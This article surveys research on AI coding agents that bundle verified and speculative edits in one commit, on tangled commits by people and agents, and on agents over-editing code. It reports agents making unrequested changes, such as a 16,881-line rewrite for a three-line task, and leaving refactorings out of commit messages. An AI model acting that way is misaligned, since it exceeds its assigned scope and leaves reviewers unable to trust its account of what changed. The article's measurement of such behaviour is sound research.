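# Bundling verified and speculative changes in code commits written by AI agents

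## What does it mean to bundle verified and speculative changes?

Bundling means putting code edits that someone has checked into the same commit as edits that rest on a guess. A commit is the unit in which programmers record changes to a project. Programmers bundled edits this way long before AI, but it matters more now because coding agents write a large share of new code. These agents are programs in which a language model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers reviewed and approved. Those engineers have to work out which parts of a change deserve a closer look.

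### Commits, tests and review

Most software projects keep their files in a version control system, usually Git, which stores the project's current and earlier states. The developer Simon Willison explains in *Using Git with coding agents* that a Git project lives in a repository, a folder whose changes Git tracks. Each commit is a timestamped set of changes to one or more files, with an author and a message describing them. The commits form a history, and a programmer can return to the state of the project after any of them.

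The changes take the form of a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add to turn one version of the code into another. A patch consists of hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines. Correcting one misspelled word produces one hunk, while renaming a function that ten files use produces at least ten.

On a shared project, authors usually open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version. Other programmers read the patch, comment on it and approve or reject it, while a server runs the project's tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer.

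*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one such pull request, in which the agent Devin proposed a faster scheduling function for the calendar software Cal.com. Devin claimed in the description that the running time had dropped from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, and added a test that fails if the function takes two seconds or more. Three minutes later a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, suggested a tighter limit. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the pull request. Nobody reported running the measurement again.

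### One commit with three edits

Suppose a shop's software has a function, `list_orders`, that fetches a customer's orders from a remote service in pages of 20. A customer with 45 orders has three pages, but the function returns only 40 orders because its loop runs while the page number is less than the last page's number, which skips the last page. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent returns a single commit with three edits and the message "Fix missing last page of results".

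- Edit A changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" and adds a test with 45 orders. On the old code the test fails, with 40 orders; on the new code it passes.
- Edit B adds a guard: if the caller supplies no customer, the function returns an empty list. Until now it stopped with an error.
- Edit C raises the time the function waits for the remote service from 10 seconds to 60. The agent has seen no slow responses. Its hunch is that slow pages might go missing too.

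All the project's tests pass, old and new.

Edit A is a verified edit because a check that bears on that particular edit supports it. Edits B and C are speculative edits because each rests on a guess, and every check would have given the same result if that guess were wrong. Edit B assumes that a missing customer means "no orders". If another part of the program has actually lost the customer's number, the guard hides the fault, and the tests won't reveal it because none of them calls the function without a customer. The tests don't check the timeout in edit C either, because they replace the remote service with a stand-in that answers at once. They would pass with a timeout of 10 seconds, 60 seconds or an hour.

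Both speculative edits might be improvements, but we can't assume they are harmless. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming tasks, and identified the pieces of code that the task's tests did not need. Of the pieces they probed, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs, as Edit B does.

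### Degrees of verification

Edits can be verified to different degrees. The weakest support is reasoning alone, where a person or a model has read the code and concluded that it should work. Edit B has only this support, because no test reaches the line that returns the empty list. Running an edit without a crash is slightly better, but catches little besides misspelled names. A test that runs the edited line and compares the output with an expected answer is better still. Edit C has this support, because every test that fetches orders uses the new timeout, but removing C would not change any of the results. The strongest support is a check that fails without the edit. Only edit A has one, and the developer can see that it failed on the old code.

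For a bug fix, the usual evidence of this kind is a fail-to-pass test like the one that comes with edit A. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, cannot have such a test because the correct result is the same before and after. The evidence comes instead from existing tests that would fail if the restructuring went wrong. Google's *Small CLs*, guidance for engineers on how large a change should be, asks for that coverage. In both cases, a check counts as evidence if it would have come out differently had the edit been wrong.

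A test can easily fail to meet this criterion when the claim is about speed. A test that checks only a function's output passes whether the code is fast or slow, so showing that a function is faster requires a measurement. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found that 37% changed tests, but only 11% included a performance test or a benchmark. They then reran 30 merged fixes that had all changed a test, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse.

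A test also has to check the right edit. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pull request may change test code and unrelated program code. Some researchers therefore count a test change as belonging to a code change only when the two are linked, for instance because the test exercises a method that the same contribution modifies. That rule is still too loose for the shop example, where the new test exercises `list_orders` and all three edits modify it. Under the rule, the test would also count for B and C. Removing the edits one at a time and rerunning the tests would expose the error.

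Two further cautions apply even to edit A. First, its test shows that the loop reaches the third page of a stand-in, but not whether the real service numbers its pages the same way. *VeeReview* (2026), which traces the evidence behind agents' pull requests, looks for verification at several levels, only one of which is the unit test, a test of one component on its own. Second, the failing run in the example is fairly unusual. Goel and colleagues found that agents write most of their tests after the fix, and that few of those tests show a run that fails and then passes. Without that run, a test may well be capable of failing on the old code, but nobody has confirmed that it does.

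### Number of purposes and strength of evidence

Programmers call a commit tangled when it serves more than one development purpose, such as a bug fix plus an unrelated refactoring. An atomic commit makes one logical change and leaves the project working. One logical change can take several separate edits, or hunks. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, switching a program's default storage system requires one edit to the list of available systems and another to the default setting, and the program fails to load if only one is made. Google likewise asks programmers to keep a change and its tests together and usually to separate refactorings from bug fixes, though it allows small cleanups.

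These terms describe how many purposes a commit's edits serve, not how well each edit has been checked. Edits can be well or poorly checked whether the commit has one purpose or several.

| | Every edit verified | At least one edit speculative |
|---|---|---|
| **One purpose** | Edit A with its test | Edit C in a commit of its own |
| **Several purposes** | Edit A plus a fix to the sorting of orders, each with a test that failed before | Edits A, B and C together |

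Single-purpose guesses are an ordinary part of professional work, so a project that always gets atomic commits can still accept unverified code. In March 2019, for example, Chromium browser developer Kevin Strohbehn committed *Speculative fix for Null-dereference crash*, which targeted a crash that occurs when a program follows a reference that points to nothing. The commit had one stated purpose, a colleague reviewed it, and its title made clear that the fix was a guess.

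Grouping edits by purpose will not reliably separate the guesses from the checked work either. The agent in the shop example added the longer timeout, edit C, because slow pages might go missing, the same complaint that edit A addresses. A careful person could put A and C in one commit called "Return all orders" and B in another. The first commit would look atomic but would still be a bundle. Conversely, a commit containing A and the sorting fix, B, would be tangled but contain no guess.

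### What bundling can cost

The first possible problem is with review. The pass mark on a pull request applies to the whole proposed version, so the unchecked edits B and C appear under the same mark as the checked edit A. A reviewer who has read the message, seen a sensible new test and noted that everything passes may only glance at the timeout. This would be trust transfer, a greater readiness to accept an unchecked edit because it comes with a checked one. That is a hypothesis, and settling it would take experiments on reviewers. Even a reviewer who notices that the timeout is a guess can't object to it without holding up a good fix.

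Other problems appear later. Suppose that after some months, the remote service starts to hang occasionally. The shop's order page used to time out after 10 seconds and offer a retry button, but now it freezes for a minute. This is a regression, a fault that breaks something that worked before, and nobody remembers what changed.

Couder (2009) argues in *Fighting regressions with git bisect* that test suites are good at revealing that a bug exists but not so good at revealing where it came in. The `git bisect` command helps find the commit that introduced it. The developer names one commit that has the bug and an earlier one that does not. Git picks a commit roughly halfway between them, the developer or a script tests it, and the result rules out about half of the remaining candidates. The process then repeats, so the number of steps grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of commits.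 Git's manual gives an example with 675 versions left and roughly 10 steps to go, and Couder gives one with 10,928 versions and roughly 14 steps.

Bisecting finds the first bad commit but not which change inside it caused the bug. In the shop example, it ends at "Fix missing last page of results", which contains three possible causes and has a message that directs attention to a change that didn't cause the bug. Three changes are manageable, but real patches are bigger. Jiang and colleagues collected 453 agent-written patches that caused regressions, and the median patch had 24 hunks across seven files. If an agent had committed such a patch in one piece, bisecting would leave the developer with all 24 hunks to check.

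Making commits smaller adds few steps to a bisect search. If every commit in a history became three, the search would need about 1.6 more steps, the base-2 logarithm of three. The code does have to run after each commit, which is why the Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* guide requires the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series. The developer has to skip versions that do not run, and the search may then end with a list of candidates. The code does not have to be correct after each commit, since bisecting identifies faulty versions by running them and seeing them fail a test.

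After finding the commit, the developer will want to undo it with `git revert`, which reverses the entire commit and records the reversal as a new one. The page stops freezing, but customers with 45 orders see only 40 again. The reversal also removes edit A's test, so the remaining tests all pass even though the old bug is back. The developer can avoid this by using a Git option that applies the reversal without committing it, then restoring edit A by hand. But to do that, they must know that the commit contained a good fix and be able to tell which lines belong to it.

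Agents have made some of this work easier. Willison reports that they can write the test script that `git bisect` needs and can edit existing commits, even to remove a single file from one. Removing a file would not help the shop, because all three edits are in the same function. An agent could still separate the hunks, but it would have to work out for itself which ones were guesses. That would have been easiest to record when the first agent made the edits. If the original commit message had said that no test covered the timeout, the reviewer could have questioned it and the later developer could have checked it first, but the commit would have been just as hard to revert.

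## How often do people and coding agents mix purposes in one commit?

Commits rarely record which of their edits someone checked, so researchers have instead counted how many purposes a commit serves. Published estimates of the share of people's bug fixes that mix purposes range from about 15% to 50%, largely because the studies define mixing differently. Results for agents conflict. On one set of shared tasks, agents included refactorings in their patches less often than people did, but in a matched sample of real pull requests, agents' contributions served several purposes more than three times as often as people's.

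### Tangled bug fixes by people

Most counts of human tangling concern bug fixes, because researchers who build tools for finding or repairing bugs need to know which changed lines fixed the bug. Kim Herzig and Andreas Zeller established the term in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013). *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reviews that work and later studies. Herzig and Zeller tried to classify 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects. They found that 298 were tangled and 251 were not, and could not decide about the other 2,498. They estimated that at least 15% of bug fixes are tangled. Based on the counts alone, the share could be anywhere from 10%, if every undecided commit had a single purpose, to 92%, if none did.

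Three later teams also looked at bug fixes. Nguyen and colleagues (2013) classified whole commits, while Kochhar and colleagues (2014) and Mills and colleagues (2020) checked whether the change to each file helped fix the bug.

| Count | What the researchers labelled | Tangled share |
|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | 3,047 commits, most of them undecided | At least 15% of commits |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,296 commits from eight projects | 23% of commits |
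| Kochhar and colleagues | 498 file changes in fixes for 100 bugs | 28% of file changes |
| Mills and colleagues | 2,311 file changes in fixes for 803 bugs | 32–50% of file changes |
| Herbold and colleagues | 289,904 lines in fixes for 2,328 bugs | 12–35% of bugs |

Estimates differ partly because some studies count commits and others count files. Suppose a fix touches one program file, one test file and one page of documentation. A researcher counting commits would probably call it one untangled commit, while a researcher counting files would find three changes, two of which don't correct anything. Mills and colleagues also treated all purely added code as tangled, even where the addition was the repair, so Herbold and colleagues turn the 50% figure into a range.

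Herbold and colleagues had four people independently label each changed line in bug-fixing commits from 28 open-source Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. The labels were bug fix, test, documentation, refactoring, whitespace and unrelated improvement, and a label counted only if at least three people agreed on it. Of the changed lines, 25.1% helped to correct a bug, 39.6% were tests and 14.0% were documentation. In the programs' own code, excluding tests and examples, 49.2% of the changed lines belonged to the fix, 21.7% were documentation, and 4.3% were refactorings or unrelated improvements.

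So most of the other changes committed with a human bug fix are good practice, such as adding tests and comments. Herbold and colleagues call this tangling benign, because anyone who wants only the fix can filter out the tests and comments automatically. Refactorings and unrelated improvements in the program's own code are a problem for people studying program repair, and they affected between 12% and 35% of the bugs.

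That range is wide because the labellers often disagreed. The 12% assumes that every disputed line belonged to the fix, and the 35% assumes that none did. The labellers reached no agreement on 14.3% of the lines in the program's own code. Most of these disputes were about whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. Inattention would produce far fewer disputes, so even careful readers can't always tell which purpose an edit serves.

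Using a common definition removes some of the conflict between the earlier counts. When Herbold and colleagues applied rules like those of Kochhar and Mills to their own data, they found that 39–48% of the changes to Java files were tangled, which agrees with Mills and colleagues but not with Kochhar and colleagues' 28%. Herbold and colleagues' range of 12–35% also includes Herzig and Zeller's 15%. For established Java projects before 2020, a fair baseline is that between one in eight and one in three bug fixes contained a change to program code that the fix did not need. People also tend to tangle only a few concerns at once; *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) cites earlier findings that over 90% of tangled commits involve three or fewer.

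### Refactorings in agents' patches

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by using the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. It compared the patches that human developers wrote for these issues with 4,608 patches from three agent frameworks (the scaffolding around the model), SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless, each run with 12 language models. About a fifth of the agents' patches were empty or did not apply to the code, and two more rolled a whole project back to an older version. Excluding these left 3,691 agent patches.

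None of the issues was primarily a request for refactoring, so Tian and colleagues treated every refactoring in a patch as tangled. They found the refactorings with RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the structure of Java code before and after a change. It recognises more than 100 types of refactoring, such as renaming a variable or moving part of a method into a new method.

The agents' patches contained at least one refactoring in 21.43% of cases, compared with 36.72% for human patches. Agent patches averaged 0.66 refactorings each, and human patches averaged 1.75. The agents' rate varied by framework, from 14.68% for OpenHands to 25.85% for SWE-agent, and by model, from 11.46% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.78% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

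A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better discipline. The human rate includes refactorings that the fix needed, for example when a method had to accept an extra piece of information. Tian and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the agents met this need only in part. The agents' patches contained a refactoring 30% of the time on issues where the human developer had refactored, and 17% of the time on issues where the human had not. The latter group of refactoring patches, 393 in total, makes up half of all agent patches with refactorings and is the most likely to contain something the task didn't call for.

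Tian and colleagues also report that agents used more types of refactoring than people did, 73 against 46. This comparison is weak because the agents made 2,429 refactorings and people made 224, which gave the agents far more chances to use different types. All 73 types appear in SWE-agent's patches. OpenHands used 36 types in 272 refactorings and Agentless used 35 in 454, so both showed less variety than people despite making more refactorings.

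The link between refactoring and broken code is more informative. A Java program has to compile before any test can run. Tian and colleagues found that patches with a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after controlling for task difficulty, model, framework, patch size and other factors. If a patch without a refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a comparable patch with one would have a chance of about 30%. Refactorings that changed methods were associated with the worst results, and those that removed something with better ones.

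For example, one failure involved an issue in Jackson, a data-handling library, that required a second version of a method, with an additional input. The 22 successful agent patches added the second version and left the first unchanged. Agentless, running Qwen2.5-72B, instead added the input to the existing method. The class then lacked a method that its parent class required, so it did not compile.

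Tian and colleagues found no significant association between refactoring and correctness, which they measured by whether a patch passed all of the benchmark's tests. This is surprising given the association between refactoring and compile failures, since code that does not compile cannot pass a test. One possible explanation is that many of the patches that failed to compile would have been wrong anyway. The measure is also noisy, since 17 of the 128 human patches fail the benchmark's own tests. The refactorings also may not have caused the compile failures, because a model that misinterprets the code might both restructure it needlessly and break it.

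Whatever caused the compile failures, a patch that does not compile cannot have passed any test in its final form, so none of its edits is verified, including the ones that serve the task.

### Extreme cases and a misleading percentage

*Refactoring Runaway* takes its name from a case on GitHub. The issue was a request to remove three lines of unused code, but the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files, and developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious type of security flaw. In a second case, the task was only to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would pass. The agent also added protective code, and a developer told it to limit the changes to the "absolute minimum". Neither case is among the 3,691 patches, and the two cases don't show how often agents stray this far from a small task.

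Tian and colleagues also report that, among agents' patches that contained a refactoring, 50.44% to 71.28% had some refactoring that was unsafe or not needed. They used two language models to make these judgements, mainly to decide what RefUntangle, a tool for trimming patches, should remove or repair. Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged 399 of 791 patches and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 561 of 787, or 11% and 15% of all 3,691 patches. The judgements are uncertain because they were not checked against a large set of human labels, and the two models differed by more than 20 percentage points on nearly the same patches.

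All of these rates are out of date, because the 12 models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025. The detection tool also adds some error. When Herbold and colleagues used an early version of RefactoringMiner, their labellers agreed that 21.6% of the lines it had marked as refactoring were part of the bug fix. Tian and colleagues used a later version, which should be more accurate, but it still recognises only the shape of a change and can't determine why someone made it.

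### Refactorings that the commit message leaves out

The most widely used source on agents' work in real projects is AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RefactoringMiner on 14,998 AIDev commits that changed Java files and found 15,451 refactorings. Of these, 53.9% were in commits whose messages contained no words signaling an intention to refactor. The researchers interpret this as a sign of tangling, in which an agent tidies nearby code while implementing a feature or fixing a bug.

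The 53.9% is a share of refactorings, and the corresponding share of commits is much smaller. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 commits, and 3,907 of these had a message that matched the word list. The other 1,882, which contain the 53.9%, make up 12.5% of all commits and about a third of those with any refactoring.

The 1,882 commits with undeclared refactorings also averaged 4.4 refactorings each, compared with 1.8 in commits whose messages declared them. Horikawa and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents refactor more when they state the intention. But their comparison appears to include the 9,209 other commits that contain no refactoring, which pulls the typical value for commits without a stated intention down to zero. Undeclared refactorings are not limited to the occasional renamed variable, but the averages of 4.4 and 1.8 don't establish that they are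 usually bigger, because a few very large commits may have had a large effect on both.

The word list is the larger problem. It comes from earlier research on how developers describe refactoring, and it includes "Fix\*", "Add\*", "Chang\*" and "Remov\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. If the agent had also renamed a few variables in the shop commit from the first section, "Fix missing last page of results", the word "Fix" would have been enough to label the commit an intentional refactoring, even though it tangled refactoring with a bug fix. This error makes tangling look rarer than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because the list contains "Simplifi\*", which does not match "Simplify". A commit called "Simplify date parsing" could contain only refactoring and still end up in the unlabelled group.

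We therefore can't treat 53.9% as an estimate of tangled refactoring, or even as a lower or upper limit. The figure also mostly reflects one product, since Codex made 89.3% of the commits and Claude Code made 86 commits. Horikawa and colleagues give no equivalent percentage for people, so we can't tell from this result whether agents leave refactorings out of their commit messages more often than human programmers do.

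### Agents' pull requests compared with people's

The best evidence that agents mix more purposes than people do comes from a smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025). Watanabe, Li and colleagues collected 567 pull requests from February to April 2025 whose descriptions included the line that Claude Code adds to its work, and matched them with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same projects without the tool. They then labelled 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 merged human ones by hand, using ten categories that included bug fixes, features, refactoring, tests and documentation. More than one category applied to 39.9% of the agent pull requests and 12.2% of the human ones.

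Because of the matching, differences between projects or programmers cannot easily explain such a gap. But many of the combinations are harmless. The most common were a feature with tests, a refactoring with tests and a bug fix with tests. Google asks programmers to keep a change and its tests together, so by that standard these pull requests might have only one purpose.

By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the average agent pull request falls under 1.57 headings and the average human one under 1.16. Without the heading for tests, the averages are 1.38 and 1.12. Tests therefore account for about a third of the gap, and the rest comes from other kinds of work, such as refactoring, documentation and changes to how the project is built.

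Some of the remaining gap may come from how people used the tool. If a developer asks an agent for a feature, a cleanup and new documentation in one session, the pull request will have three purposes because the developer requested all three. The length of the descriptions may also have affected the labels. Agents' descriptions had a median length of 355 words, against 56 for people, and a longer description is more likely to mention a secondary purpose that a labeller would otherwise miss. A pull request with several purposes can still consist of several atomic commits. Watanabe and colleagues did not label the commits separately, so their result is about mixed pull requests and is only indirect evidence about tangled commits.

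Studies comparing the size of agents' and people's changes conflict, so they don't settle which group mixes purposes more often. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, both groups changed a median of two files, but agents added 48 lines and people added 24. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones in AIDev and found that the human ones touched more files and added and deleted more lines.

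Ogenrwot and Businge express these differences as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one, minus the chance that it is smaller. Delta was 0.45 for the number of files, a medium difference, and 0.28 for added lines, a small one. Unlike Watanabe and colleagues, they did not pair the pull requests by author and project, so the human ones may be larger because they were for bigger tasks.

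Ogenrwot and Businge report that the largest difference between people's and agents' pull requests was in the number of commits (delta of 0.54), with more in people's. Their totals do not fit that finding, since they list 440,295 commits for the agents, or about 18 per pull request, against fewer than five for people. *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) counts only 86,315 commits in 33,580 pull requests by the same five agents, or fewer than three each. The total of 440,295 probably counts one entry for every changed file.

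Even an accurate commit count would reveal little about how many purposes a pull request serves. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that Devin's pull requests contain significantly more commits than comparable human ones, and Codex's significantly fewer. One explanation it offers is that developers had to revise Devin's code after the first attempt. Five commits might therefore represent five purposes, or one purpose and four rounds of corrections. A pull request with one commit might serve one purpose or contain many unrelated edits.

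### Newer counts

Two studies from October 2026 measure particular combinations of changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines pull requests that change both a program and the files that control how it is installed and run. These made up 4.48% and 4.55% of merged agent pull requests in two datasets. Copilot and Devin had the highest rates across both datasets, and Codex had the lowest. The pull requests date from June and July 2025, so the results describe agents that were more than a year old when the study was published.

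*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers a much more common combination, code and documentation. Of 29,669 agent pull requests, 36.8% changed both. The rate was 44.8% for features and 23.2% for fixes. The study treats the other 63.2% as the problem, because documentation that nobody updates stops matching the program. A strict count of purposes would penalize pull requests that change both, even though updating them together keeps the documentation accurate. The two studies show how much the rate of "mixed" changes depends on which combinations a researcher counts.

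Jiang and colleagues took 131 patches by an agent running a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had another agent split each one by purpose. The patches had a median of seven files and 21 hunks. The median patch was split into eight commits, and under 1% were left whole. This shows that a newer agent's work can contain many separable changes, but not how often it does, because the researchers deliberately chose large patches with several purposes. Each patch also combines everything the agent did over a series of development rounds. A human programmer would probably have made several commits over the same stretch of work, but the study did not include a human comparison.

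The number eight also depends on the method. Two other splitting tools, run on the same patches, produced medians of five and six commits per patch. Like Herbold and colleagues' labellers, the tools differed in where they separated one purpose from the next.

### Agents' changes that developers reversed

If agents often add unwanted changes, some of those changes should later be reverted. Oukay and colleagues searched their 33,580 agent pull requests and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit reverting an earlier change, with rates from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They then read 500 of these commits to find the reasons. The most common was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), followed by code that did not work correctly (22.13%). Other reasons included poor code quality (17.71%) and problems with external software packages (12.47%).

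Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with the scope of a change and with understanding its context. The reasons for the reversals give some support to this, since overengineering means doing more than the task requires. But overengineering is counted together with side effects, which even a focused edit can have, so at most about a fifth of the reversals came from agents doing too much.

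The overall rate is harder to interpret because a pull request with a single commit has no earlier commit of its own to reverse. Codex's pull requests usually have very few commits, with an average of 1.2 in Horikawa and colleagues' Java sample. Its low rate may therefore reflect how few commits it makes more than the quality of its work. A search within pull requests also misses any change that someone reverses later in a separate one.

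Reversals also depend on somebody noticing the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of a human review. It also cites Rahman and Shihab (2026), who followed agents' code after it entered projects. Developers modified it less often than human code, but a larger share of the modifications were corrections. Oukay and colleagues give no rate for people in their summary, so we can't tell from the 2.66% figure whether agents' changes are reversed unusually often.

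### Do agents tangle more than people?

The evidence does not show that agents generally mix purposes more often than people do. Tian and colleagues found that agents were less likely than people to include a refactoring when both worked on the same 128 Java issues. Watanabe and colleagues found that, among everyday pull requests from the same developers, Claude Code's were more likely to serve several purposes, though tests explain part of the difference. These findings are compatible because the first study counted only refactorings in solutions to single, well-defined issues, while the second counted every kind of work in tasks that developers had chosen and described themselves.

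The evidence best supports the conclusion that agents of early 2025 delivered more kinds of work at once than people did, but were no more likely to include refactorings in a fix. We don't know whether this holds for the agents of late 2026, because the only figures here from a newer model come from patches that Jiang and colleagues selected for being mixed.

None of these counts measures bundling. For example, the shop commit corrects a loop and adds a test (edit A), adds a guard against a missing customer (edit B) and lengthens a timeout (edit C). None of the three edits is a refactoring, so RefactoringMiner would find nothing, and both Tian and colleagues' method and Horikawa and colleagues' method would class the commit as untangled. By Ogenrwot and Businge's measures, it would be a small, localised change to one or two files.

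Herbold and colleagues' labellers would read every line and judge its purpose. Since edits A and C address the same complaint, three out of four labellers might well agree that the timeout is part of the bug fix. That label would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the timeout was a guess.

Watanabe and colleagues' method could give the most misleading result. They might well classify the commit as both a bug fix and a test change, and so count it as having several purposes. The second label would come only from the test for edit A, which is the only evidence in the commit. Without that test, all three edits would be unverified, yet the commit would look more focused.

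## How much do models change beyond what the task needs?

Some models make close to the smallest possible repair, while others rewrite much of the surrounding code. Researchers can measure the difference by deliberately breaking a working program, so that they know exactly what a repair has to change. Real commits lack that reference point, and even careful readers disagreed about which lines a bug fix needed. On one set of small planted bugs, GPT-5.5 made about four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. In another test, where the code needed no repair, agents edited it in 35% to 65% of cases.

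### Measuring extra edits with planted bugs

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started with 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They used a program to plant one or two small bugs in each solution, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", shifting a list index by one, or removing a check for empty input. They kept a broken version only if it failed the problem's tests. The smallest repair undoes the planted bugs. It changes one token (a name, number or symbol) for half of the problems, and never touches more than two lines.

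Each model received the specification and the broken function, with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues then calculated how much larger the model's edit was than the smallest repair:

excess edit distance = d(model's output, buggy code) − d(correct code, buggy code)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Comments and formatting do not count. The published averages cover only repairs that pass the tests.

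Suppose the shop's `list_orders` function is 40 tokens long and its only bug is the "less than" sign that skips the last page. The correct repair replaces one token, so its distance from the buggy code is 1/40, or 0.025. If a model makes that repair and also adds the eight-token guard against a missing customer, its output is 48 tokens long and differs from the buggy code by nine tokens. That distance is 9/48, or about 0.19, which exceeds the correct repair's distance by about 0.16.

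If the model had lengthened the timeout instead of adding the guard, it would have changed one extra token. The distance would be 2/40 and the excess 0.025. The guard therefore scores more than six times as high, although both changes are guesses and it was the timeout that later froze the order page. Excess distance measures how much extra change there is to read, not how much could go wrong.

Excess distance seems to measure the reading burden well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them found one repair in a pair easier to review, it was the one with the lower excess distance about 95% of the time.

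### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting and found an average excess of 0.195. The table shows some of these combinations, all with reasoning turned on. Added complexity is the increase in a score that rises with branches and nesting in the code.

| Model | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
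| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

The median function in the benchmark has 102 tokens. If a model only inserts code, Opus 4.7's average excess corresponds to about nine unnecessary tokens in a function of that length, and GPT-5.5's to about 45.

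The excess varied widely around these averages, and mild over-editing was common. Zhu and colleagues had five leading models repair 2,000 broken functions each and examined the 8,195 repairs that passed. About a third were no larger than the reference repair, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530, or 6.5%, had an excess of 0.5 or more, and GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those.

Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce excess changes. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 0.30, almost the same as the much older GPT-4.1 at 0.31. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's excess from 0.08 to 0.06 but raised GPT-5.4's from 0.33 to 0.39.

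The models that changed the most code also tended to fail more often. Rewriting probably caused some of these failures, since GPT-5 failed 29% of the tasks even though the bugs were one-token errors in ten-line functions. The original code settles details that the specification leaves open, and a model that replaces the code has to guess them. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by a third and raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 72% to 81%, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the excess figures miss some of the worst over-editing, because they exclude failed repairs.

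The test may also exaggerate how much models over-edit in ordinary work. The instruction "Fix and complete my function" could reasonably suggest that something is missing, and the models had no way to know that the rest of the function was correct. They also wrote out the whole function, which makes rewriting easy, whereas coding agents usually edit selected lines of a file. The biggest limitation is that the functions are short, averaging about ten lines with a maximum of 34, so the results don't show how many unneeded changes a model would make in a project with hundreds of files.

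### What the extra code does

In one example, a function had an off-by-one error in one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code that checked the input, converted its type, hid missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed all five of the task's tests, but so does a one-line patch. Zhu and colleagues then gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

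Some types of bug led to more unnecessary rewriting than others. The average excess was highest, at 0.35, for errors in the bounds of a slice (the part of a list that the code selects), followed by errors in list indexes (0.24), sort order (0.24) and comparison signs (0.21). Models fixed 87% of the slice errors, a higher rate than for the other types, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these bugs are ambiguous. For example, an off-by-one index can look like a missing length check. The slice figure may rest on few functions, though, because only three of the 400 original tasks contained such a bug.

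GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 largest repairs into five categories, and one repair could belong to several.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 corrected a check on numeric data, then added JSON parsing and support for other input types |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
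| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 turned a plot into a richer one with extra lines, labels and a legend |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in list of common words to ignore |

A model labelled other models' code as well as its own, which is a potential weakness. When five models labelled a sample independently, their labels agreed well on four of the categories but only moderately on changed outputs, so the 34.7% for that category is a rough figure. The share of defensive checks may also be higher here than elsewhere, because about 23% of the planted bugs altered or removed such a check, which would steer a model toward input validation.

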